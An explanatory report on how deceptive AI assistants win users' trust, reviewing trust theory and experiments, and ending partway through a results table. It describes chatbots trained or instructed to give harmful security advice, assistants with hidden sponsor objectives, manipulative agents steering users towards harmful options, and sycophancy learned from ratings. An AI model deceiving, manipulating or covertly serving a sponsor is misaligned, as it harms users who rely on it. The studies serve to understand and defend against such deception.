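# How deceptive AI gains users' trust, and how users can be protected

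## Trust, trustworthiness and deception

People take advice from AI systems about what to buy, what a symptom might mean, how to word a legal letter and which hotel to book. These systems are mostly AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language and can increasingly act for the user. Few users can inspect how an assistant works, and they often lack the knowledge to check its answers. They have to decide how far to rely on it from what they can see, and an assistant that is incompetent or serves someone else's interests may look much like a good one. Research on this problem comes from psychology, philosophy, computer security and the study of how people use computers, and researchers in these fields do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

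### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system when the user would lose something by being wrong about it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a theory of trust between people at work, similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose needs trust, while someone who asks it for a limerick does not, because they have nothing to lose.

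Reliance is something the user does, such as following a recommendation. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who defines relying on a thing as acting on the supposition that it will do what one expects. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, an office worker may follow a program's recommendation because the firm insists on it. A person may also say in a survey that she trusts an assistant and then ignore its recommendations. Over-reliance means following a system's recommendations when they are wrong, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow.

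A system is trustworthy if it deserves the trust a user places in it, which requires both competence and service to the user's interests. Trustworthiness comes in degrees and varies with the task. The same assistant may deserve trust to translate a Portuguese menu but not to prepare a tax return. A system can also be predictable without being trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody risks telling him anything.

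| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The user trusts it | Well-placed trust: the user gets good help | Misplaced trust: the user acts on bad or self-serving advice |
| The user does not trust it | Misplaced distrust: the user goes without good help | Well-placed distrust: the user avoids the harm |

People can be harmed by distrusting a trustworthy AI (the lower left-hand cell) as well as by trusting an untrustworthy one (the upper right-hand cell). A general warning against AI will tend to make people distrust trustworthy systems too. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people who refuse a good assistant may lose personalised teaching, better productivity at work or even access to services. They also expect this distrust to be concentrated in particular groups,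 including older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off.

A user in the upper right-hand cell has not necessarily been foolish. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence from trust in something that is trustworthy. A deceiver manipulates that evidence, so more effective deception makes the victim's trust more reasonable.

### What people judge in an adviser

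Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on why one person trusts another and reduced a long list of traits to three. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the truster's perception that the person holds to principles the truster finds acceptable. A firm that openly pursues profit above all else is consistent, but a customer who rejects that principle will not see it as having integrity by this definition.

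Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A very able mentor could help the employee but might not. Even if the mentor is also known for integrity, the employee may not confess a mistake, because the mentor might use the information for the company's good at the employee's expense. A mentor who is fond of the employee but knows little about the firm could do real damage to the employee's career. Ability, integrity and benevolence can therefore vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, when people have only reputation to go on, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties deal with each other. They added that some people are more willing than others to trust someone they know nothing about. These were propositions about trust between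 people, which they left for others to test.

All three factors are perceptions, so the model explains trust in a skilled fraud as well as it explains trust in an honest person. Manzini and colleagues consider when trust in an AI assistant is justified, and they require both competence and alignment. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with the user's values and interests, which covers both benevolence and integrity. Its developer must have the competence to build a capable assistant, and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

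The developer matters because an assistant can work exactly as designed and still fail its user. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who sees an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit the user's tastes. The developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. Accuracy tests would not reveal a fault. Alignment can also fail by accident. If a developer trains a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople swap remedies, for example, its advice may sound compelling but be unsafe. Their argument is philosophical and is not tested by experiment. Five of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind and the sixth at Google Research, though they say plainly that a developer's commercial aims may compete with users' interests.

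### Is trust in a machine a category mistake?

Some philosophers think the very idea of a trustworthy machine is confused. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called it "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 article, excerpted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to an older distinction in moral philosophy between trusting a person, who can betray us, and relying on a thing, which can only disappoint us. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) illustrates the intuition by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car.

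Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, such as goodwill or a sense of moral obligation towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no such motives, so the concept does not apply to them, and they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The philosopher Mark Ryan proposes speaking of "reliable AI" instead. Freiman warns that if people talk as though software could betray them, responsibility may shift from the company to the program, which nobody can hold to account.

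Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in AI and trust in people are two notions with a common core. Both arise where a person is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome, and both require reliability and something more. For people, the further requirement is goodwill or obligation, while for AI systems it is qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. Manzini and colleagues add that many users experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and that this experience is what exposes them to harm. *Data over dialogue*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, resists this kind of reply, arguing that the way people talk does not show that machines are proper objects of trust.

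That seems right, but the word is still useful. Experimenters can measure a user's willingness to rely on a system at some risk, whatever mental states the system lacks. Software can also be competent and serve the user's interests without having any goodwill. Metzinger himself warned in his article that an untrustworthy corporation or government that owns good, robust AI will be able to behave unethically more effectively.

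### Four ways to fail a user

The most familiar failure is honest error, where the system gives a wrong answer and nobody gains by it. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed a marketing manager who had asked ChatGPT for the current thought leaders in her industry. It gave her a mix of real and made-up names.

In cases of exaggerated competence, a user believes the system is more capable than it is, perhaps because of advertising or excited press coverage. Manzini and colleagues note that people also tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and that chatbots produce believable text even when it is untrue.

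A system may also serve the interests of its operator (the company that runs it) or of a sponsor who pays that company, as the holiday assistant does. Finally, an attacker may have tampered with it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of trust in workplace chatbots, describes the risk of someone altering a technical-support chatbot so that it persuades employees to weaken their own security. The employees may then be right to trust their employer, and the employer right to trust the developer, even though the chatbot is untrustworthy.

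Better models make fewer honest errors, and they also reduce exaggerated competence if the advertised claims stay the same. They don't prevent deception by a sponsor or an attacker, who will find a more capable assistant more useful.

### Which failures are deception, and whether it needs intent

Deception means causing false beliefs in a way that serves an aim other than the truth, whether that aim belongs to the system, its operator or an attacker. By this definition, the altered support chatbot is deceptive, but an honest error is not. The holiday assistant deceives its user if he believes that its recommendations follow his tastes and the company profits from leaving him in that belief. An assistant that clearly labelled its paid listings would not deceive him. A vendor who exaggerates a product's accuracy to sell it deceives the buyer, but a user who overrates a chatbot unprompted has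 made a mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Deception is traditionally defined as causing someone to believe something false, but *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes the criticism that this definition covers innocent mistakes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the language model itself considers false. This is hard to establish for a machine, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition and draws on research on animals, where scientists face the same difficulty.

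The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also defines deception functionally. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and so benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition excludes hallucination, the fluent invention of falsehoods, because the system gains nothing from it. The definition fits the holiday assistant less neatly, since the commission goes to the company.

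Intent can still be considered without any claim about machine minds, because the test for it applies to the people who designed the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. Suppose customers would book the paying hotels whatever the assistant recommended. If the travel company would then have been just as content with an honest ranking, the bookings were its reason for choosing the dishonest one, so it intended them.

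Whether the model itself intends to deceive is a separate and harder question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time its output describes a trade and a cover-up, though nothing in the program favoured the lie. Shkolnikov also compares a language model to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. This distinction matters much more to someone trying to repair the model than to the listener. For the protection of users, it is enough that the false belief serves the aims of someone who designed, deployed or attacked the system.

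### Banal deception

Zhan and colleagues take the term "banal" deception from Natale's work on deceptive media. It describes false beliefs that arise from the setting in which people use a program, even if the program has no intent to deceive. When a program is fluent and responsive, people tend to treat it as a person who knows things, and they rely on mental shortcuts instead of checking its answers. Designers can arrange the setting to encourage this.

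Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and then interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Among the survey respondents, 118 reported oversimplified answers, 104 outdated information, 87 factual inaccuracies and 36 fabricated stories. Afterwards, 54.1 per cent said they had carried on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6 per cent had cut down and 7.3 per cent had stopped. Fewer than one in ten said they always verified its answers. Four interviewees said their trust had fallen, while some others had come to trust ChatGPT more as they used it and saw its advantages. One admitted that he would take its answers on unfamiliar subjects as the truth.

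These figures don't measure how common the experience is, because the researchers recruited only people who said they had already encountered deceptive answers. The figures also depend on what users noticed and remembered. Much of what the respondents reported, such as out-of-date facts, is honest error under the definition above. Such an error becomes deception when someone profits from the context that makes it credible, for example when a company gives its chatbot a confident, personal voice because customers then stay longer.

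Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so does not deceive intentionally. One said, "I take it as incompetence." This is a sensible enough view of the software, but making a habit of it could harm users, because a person who puts every falsehood down to incompetence will not think to ask who gains from it. Twelve people are too few to show how widespread the habit is.

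### Why good systems do not protect users from bad ones

Users can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer that a system deserves trust from trustworthiness cues, which are visible signs such as a citation, a stated accuracy or a friendly tone. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) criticized discussions of trustworthy AI for focusing on the principles behind it and neglecting how people come to trust it, including how to protect them from "deceptive attempts to earn their trust".

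A cue of trustworthiness is informative only to the extent that untrustworthy systems don't display it. Suppose a market has 100 assistants, 90 of them trustworthy, and every trustworthy one cites its sources. If one of the ten untrustworthy assistants does too, an assistant that cites sources has a 90 in 91 chance of being trustworthy. If all ten do, the chance is 90 in 100, the same as before the user looked for citations. Making the 90 good assistants better would not protect a user who faces one of the other ten. It may even increase the risk, because good experiences teach people to believe the cue. Evidence of careful design, company practice and outside oversight is harder to fake than a tone of voice, but Manzini and colleagues concede that even this evidence signals trustworthiness without proving it.

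Making deceptive systems trustworthy would help, but an operator who takes a sponsor's money has little reason to do so, and an attacker has none. Banovic, Yang and colleagues (2023) summarize this difficulty in the title of their paper on a chess experiment, *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*.

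## Testing whether people follow an adviser that works against them

People fooled by a deceptive assistant will not report it in a survey, because they do not know it happened. Researchers who want to learn how often people trust a system they should not must therefore supply the system themselves, so that they know when its advice is bad and can see who follows it.

### How the test works

Researchers begin with tasks that have a known right answer, so they can tell when a participant was wrong to take the advice. The tasks must also be hard enough that people want help. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Ninety students who tried them beforehand got 47 per cent right, no better than guessing.

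The researcher then needs two advisers, one that deserves trust and one that does not, as alike as possible in every other way. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), trust is warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change how much people trust it. So if participants follow the bad adviser as readily as the good one, even their trust in the good one is unwarranted, though it will do them no harm. An experiment with a single adviser cannot reveal this. For example, UC Merced (2024) reported that about two-thirds of people making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though the researchers had warned them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. The robot's advice was random, but the study does not show whether the same people would have followed a good robot more often.

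The simplest way to make a bad adviser is to instruct an ordinary language model. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, which answer to argue for on each question and allowed it to use false information. For *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, the study of workplace chatbots, Brandon Lit and three colleagues instead trained two copies of Llama 3.2, one to give good security advice and the other to give bad advice. This kind of training alters the model itself, so users cannot easily avoid the bad advice by rephrasing their questions. An attacker could alter a company's chatbot in the same way before the company installs it.

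Participants must not know which adviser they have. Researchers usually also hide the study's purpose, because people who know it concerns deception will look out for it. Jones and colleagues told students that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. Lit and colleagues said they were testing the usefulness of a new security chatbot. Both teams then recorded what people did, such as switching answers or changing a computer setting.

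Afterwards the researchers reveal the deception and correct the false beliefs they created. Jones and colleagues gave each student a list of the questions with the right answers. Lit and colleagues gave a presentation on sound security practice before asking participants to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused could have their data deleted and still keep the $45 payment. The students in the Jones study had agreed at the start to "some degree of deception". This and the warning about errors may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

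### Advice at the chessboard

Chess suits these tests because a strong chess program can grade every move. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries and gives the ease of measuring decisions as one reason for choosing chess. A researcher can set up one coach that recommends strong moves and is honest about its skill, and another that recommends weak moves and boasts about its skill, then count how many moves players accept from each.

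In a study using chess, Banovic and colleagues concluded that an untrustworthy AI can deceive users and gain their trust. Even losing a game may not alert players to the deception, because a weak player often cannot tell which move lost the game or who recommended that move.

*Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which a player called Alex won while taking advice from people, some of whom were trying to make him lose. The write-up presents this as a sign that people might be able to pick out the truth, but gives several reasons for doubt. The gap in skill between Alex and his advisers was smaller than the organisers wanted, the game was short, and the deceivers suggested mostly good moves in the first half to gain his trust.

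A single game cannot show how often people recognize deceptive advisers, but it illustrates a drawback of deception, because every good move the deceivers recommended helped the player they meant to defeat. That drawback matters less to a deceiver who needs to succeed only once, for instance by persuading an employee to choose a weak password.

### An adviser that is always wrong

Each student in the experiments by Jones and colleagues first answered all 30 questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, the adviser disagreed with the student in every group.

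The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it for roughly half of the students. In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned either to learn the answers or not to. This time, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer to the last question, which the students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

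| Last question | Did students learn the right answers as they went? | The adviser had always been right | The adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. Among students who did not learn them, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, as the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance. Jones and colleagues had expected these students to notice some hints of dishonesty over four conversations, but on this measure they did not.

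The students who received feedback had a good adviser until the last question, but their trust in it was misplaced there. It talked 67 per cent of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of students who had the same adviser but never learned the right answers. Feedback protects people from an adviser that is always bad, but it can make them more vulnerable to one that gives good answers until it has something to gain from a bad one.

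Some students would have switched answers anyway. For the first two experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A student with no confidence is guessing and would switch half the time, while a student who is certain would never switch. The average for the unsure students was 40 per cent, so the 61 per cent in the top row is less dramatic than it looks. For a student who is 95 per cent confident, the formula gives only 2.5 per cent. The 21 per cent in the third row is therefore striking, especially as those students had just watched the adviser get all four answers wrong.

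Students did notice some falsehoods. On the first question, they felt confident and the adviser had no record yet. In the first two experiments combined, it persuaded 84 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. On the last question, where students felt unsure, it was as persuasive with a falsehood as with the truth. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to catch a bad adviser, but they mostly ask for advice on subjects they know little about.

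Even students who knew that the adviser was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had always been wrong rated two explanations almost equally on a seven-point scale, giving 5.7 to its having made errors and 5.9 to someone having instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Which explanation is right matters because a user who suspects that an assistant is working for someone else has reason to doubt it on any subject where that party has an interest, not only on physics.

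The adviser was persuasive partly because it could argue. In the third experiment, a hint that named an answer without giving reasons won over 17 per cent of students, compared with 42 per cent for a conversation. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent of the time. Games with human deceivers, like Alex's, may therefore understate how easily an AI adviser can fool people.

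The participants were all psychology students answering quiz questions, and wrong answers had little consequence for them. With money or health at stake, they might have thought harder, but they might also have relied more on the adviser. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow a bad medical or financial assistant. The comparison between students who learned the answers and those who did not is more reliable, because the third experiment assigned students to these two groups at random and produced the same pattern as the first two.

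### A chatbot that weakens security

Lit and colleagues gave up some of that control for more realistic working conditions. Their 15 participants, none of them security professionals, imagined that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them set it up. They used a real copy of Windows, running on a remote computer, to carry out five tasks: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock. The researchers used the good chatbot for the first three tasks, then switched to the bad one for the last two without telling the participants.

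Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, leaving three who followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants followed the bad advice on 16 of the 30 tasks where it was given. These counts are inconsistent, because eight people following it on both tasks and four following it on one would make 20. The rate of over-reliance in this study was therefore between 53 and 67 per cent.

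After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot's instructions were. The researchers sorted these ratings into trust and distrust.

| Task | What the bad chatbot advised | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports (channels for network traffic) to incoming data | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
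| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |

Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and the screen lock. They did not need technical knowledge to see the danger of leaving customers' details on an open screen. The antivirus advice was just as wrong, but it came with the plausible reason that a second program might catch what the first missed. One participant called it "a smart move". Most of those who rejected it already knew that antivirus programs should not run together, or had a low opinion of the brands the chatbot recommended.

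The screen-lock task may not be a clear example of good detection, because five of the eight participants whose ratings are recorded for the *good* chatbot distrusted it on that task too. That chatbot had begun to make up advice, and told one person that the screen could stay unlocked for up to 45 minutes. On the other four tasks, participants trusted the good chatbot in 31 cases and distrusted it in three.

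People also judged the chatbot by things that had little to do with the quality of its advice. For example, they tended to trust it more if it described the Windows menus correctly. One participant knew that turning off the screen lock was wrong and singled out that advice at the end of the session, but his trust rating still rose from two to three out of five. The researchers attributed the rise to the chatbot's accurate directions to the setting. An attacker could exploit this by giving accurate directions along with harmful advice.

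Some participants followed the chatbot's advice even though they distrusted it. One complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, but still made a password from the names of a friend and a pet. Another had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they knew no other way to configure a firewall. A warning that lowered such users' trust would not change what they did unless it also gave them another way to finish the task.

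With only 15 participants, the share of users who would follow all the bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent, even if these 15 were typical users. The numbers in the table are too small to rank the five tasks reliably.

The order of the advisers is a bigger problem. Lit and colleagues rotated the tasks so that each was paired with both chatbots, but every participant met the good chatbot first. Some may have followed the bad advice because three rounds of good advice had made them trust the advice they were given, or because they were getting tired. Nobody received bad advice from the start, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a study of 364 people by having an image-sorting or content-moderation system make its errors at the beginning of a sequence, at the end, at random points or not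 at all.

Participants also had no web access, whereas an employee with a browser might have looked up whether three characters are enough for a password. The task instructions also encouraged compliance by telling participants to act "based on the advice" of the chatbot. One participant explained, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Lit and colleagues acknowledge that people may have complied because they knew someone was observing them, but argue that employees are under similar pressure. That comparison seems fair for a compulsory workplace tool, but less so for an assistant that people choose themselves and can close at any time.

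### Counting what people follow

Lit and colleagues' main count covers only bad advice, so it measures over-reliance. A full measurement also needs to include under-reliance, the share of correct recommendations that people reject.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right. Ana follows 42 of the wrong ones and 28 of the right ones. Ben follows 12 of the wrong ones and 36 of the right ones. Clara ignores the adviser. For simplicity, suppose every question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

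| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 60 | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Right recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28 | 36 | 0 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Correct final answers, out of 100 | 46 | 84 | 60 |

Ana follows 70 per cent of both the wrong and the right recommendations, so she is not telling them apart. Ben follows 20 per cent of the wrong ones and 90 per cent of the right ones, a gap of 70 percentage points, so he makes good use even of a bad adviser. (In experiments on misleading explanations, a similar subtraction applied to trust ratings gives the "trust miscalibration gap".) Clara has no over-reliance and does better than Ana, but only because this adviser is usually wrong.

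Suppose a warning frightens Ana into following only 40 per cent of recommendations, and she still can't tell good ones from bad. Her over-reliance falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and her score with this adviser rises from 46 to 52. With an adviser that is right 90 times in 100, the same warning would cut her score from 66 to 42. A researcher who tested the warning only with the bad adviser, or who measured only over-reliance, would miss this drop.

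There is a gap in the research on whether people follow an adviser that works against them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which depends on the adviser as much as on the person. Ana would score 66 with the better adviser without becoming any more discerning.

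The students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues fall between Ana and Ben. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent of the time if it was always wrong. This 30-point gap means they could partly tell good advice from bad, at least on questions where they felt confident.

Those figures leave out the cases in which the student and the adviser agreed from the start, because the adviser may have had no influence on those answers. Suppose Ana answers each question before she sees the recommendation, and in 30 of the 60 bad cases she has already chosen the same wrong answer as the adviser. If she keeps it every time, those cases account for 30 of the 42 wrong recommendations she "followed". The adviser could mislead her only in the other 30 cases, where she began with the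 right answer, and it did so 12 times.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer reliance when the user's first answer already matches the advice, and sorts the remaining cases into four outcomes. A user who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance, in a narrower sense than the one above). A user who starts out wrong and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep her answer (incorrect self-reliance). Two ratios summarise these outcomes. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that users keep after wrong advice, which for Ana is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that users correct after right advice.

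The narrower definition of over-reliance isolates the harm that advice causes by changing someone's mind, while the broader one also counts cases where an adviser confirms a mistake that the user might otherwise have caught. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. But people often consult an assistant before they have formed a view, and someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it. Many of the published figures may therefore understate how far people follow an assistant when its advice comes first.

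Other measures show how much people use advice, but not whether they use it well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the adviser's. If a buyer values a house at £200,000, hears an adviser say £300,000 and settles on £250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the buyer has moved half of the way. Moving that far is sensible if the adviser is an honest surveyor, but it can make the buyer overpay if the adviser works for the seller. For questions with no agreed right answer, such as political ones, researchers can measure belief shift, which is the change in how true a person rates a statement, but they cannot call the result over-reliance.

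### Asking people about trust and distrust

Because people can rely on an adviser without trusting it, researchers also ask them how much they trust a system.

In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students reported more errors from the adviser that was always wrong than from the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed the two equally often on the last question. In Lit and colleagues' study, participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases with a recorded rating, but still carried out at least 16 of the 30 tasks as it advised. Those ratings partly depended on behaviour, because when a participant gave a middling score of three, the researchers used comments and actions to decide whether it meant trust or distrust.

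In both studies, people were better at judging the adviser than at acting on that judgment. A company that surveyed its staff about a compromised chatbot might see their trust fall and wrongly conclude that they were protecting themselves. Raees and Papangelis also warn of the opposite error, since people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

The questionnaire can also mislead. AI researchers most often use one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automated machines. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express suspicion and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI". Its designers regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the statements about suspicion and average all 12.

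Reversing and averaging the answers can hide large differences between people. Someone who gives every statement a 6 has strong reasons both to trust the system and to be wary of it. After reversal, her suspicious answers count as 2, and her average is 4.3. Someone with no particular view, who gives every statement a 4, averages 4.0. Their averages are almost the same, though the wary person may be ready to check the system's answers and the indifferent one may not.

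Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the single scale fits the way people answer. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail badly. The failing car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said the sky was brown. Viewers rated each system on the questionnaire, and the researchers checked whether one underlying attitude or two better explained the answers.

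Treating trust and distrust as two attitudes fitted the data better than treating them as one. On a standard measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, the two-attitude model scored 0.103 and the single-attitude model 0.157. The two-attitude model's score was still too high, but it met the usual standard on two other measures. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted a system more generally distrusted it less. But the two were not simply opposites, as trust was much more strongly correlated with positive feelings such as enthusiasm (0.41) than distrust was (−0.17).

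The wording may partly explain the result. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which can make one attitude look like two. The failures in the videos were also glaring, so the experiment confirms that the questionnaire can detect an obviously bad system, but not that it can detect a deceptive adviser, which tries to hide its faults. Newer questionnaires have the same limit. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, people rate the language model they use most on eight qualities, including truthfulness, safety and privacy, and users who have been successfully deceived will rate it highly for truthfulness.

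Separate scores for trust and distrust are still useful because the two call for different remedies. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues that a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust can reduce both excessive trust and the neglect of useful systems. The participant who relied on the chatbot's directions to the screen-lock setting but rejected its advice to turn the lock off both trusted and distrusted it, and was right each time. A single score of three out of five would not distinguish him from someone who had no opinion. With two scores, a researcher testing a warning can see whether it made people suspicious of the bad adviser and whether it also reduced their trust in the good one.

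## Testing conversational advisers with a hidden objective

Jones and colleagues' adviser and Lit and colleagues' chatbot gave advice that an expert could check and find wrong. An assistant that works for someone other than the user may not need to say anything false. For example, if a shoe company pays for a shopping assistant to favour its running shoes, the assistant can describe those shoes warmly and at length, then mention a better pair in half a sentence. The assistant has a hidden objective, an aim it pursues in the conversation without telling the user.

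Researchers cannot simply mark a conversational adviser's advice right or wrong, so they usually compare people who talk to an assistant with a hidden objective and people who do not. Some ask whether people found the assistant helpful, some measure how much people's beliefs change, and some record what people choose. One result does not imply another, since a customer may decide that shares are a good investment but never buy any.

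### How a hidden objective gets into a chatbot

The most direct way to give a chatbot a hidden objective is to write it in the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company running the chatbot that users do not normally see. The company can use the prompt to keep the model polite or to limit it to questions about banking, and can just as easily use it to promote a product. Researchers build their deceptive assistants in the same way.

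A sponsor usually influences a model by paying its operator, who changes the model's instructions or the list of products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. No customers took part, so the test doesn't measure what people would buy. Users can also reduce this steering by adding a short request. In a follow-up on other models, *Just Ask for a Table* found that the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI.

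A hidden objective can also arise without anyone choosing it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which reinforces whatever earns a high rating. If people prefer pleasing answers to accurate ones, the model becomes less accurate as it learns to please them, a familiar problem called sycophancy. The same training could reinforce any other misleading habit that users fail to notice.

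People's ratings seem to be a poor defence against such habits. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked people what they thought of an agent that had advised them on emotional problems. Eighty-six per cent found it helpful when it was secretly steering them towards a harmful response, compared with 87 per cent for an agent that was trying to help. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have almost no signal against the harmful agent. This evidence is indirect, because Sabour and colleagues gave their agents instructions and did not train them on the ratings.

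### Steering people towards harmful options

Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to receive advice on either purchases or emotional problems. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. The harmful responses to an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting about it and blaming oneself.

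Participants rated every option, talked to an agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative agent had instructions to promote one harmful option. Its scoring system gave it 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and nothing for the good one. A third agent had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and false urgency.

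| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
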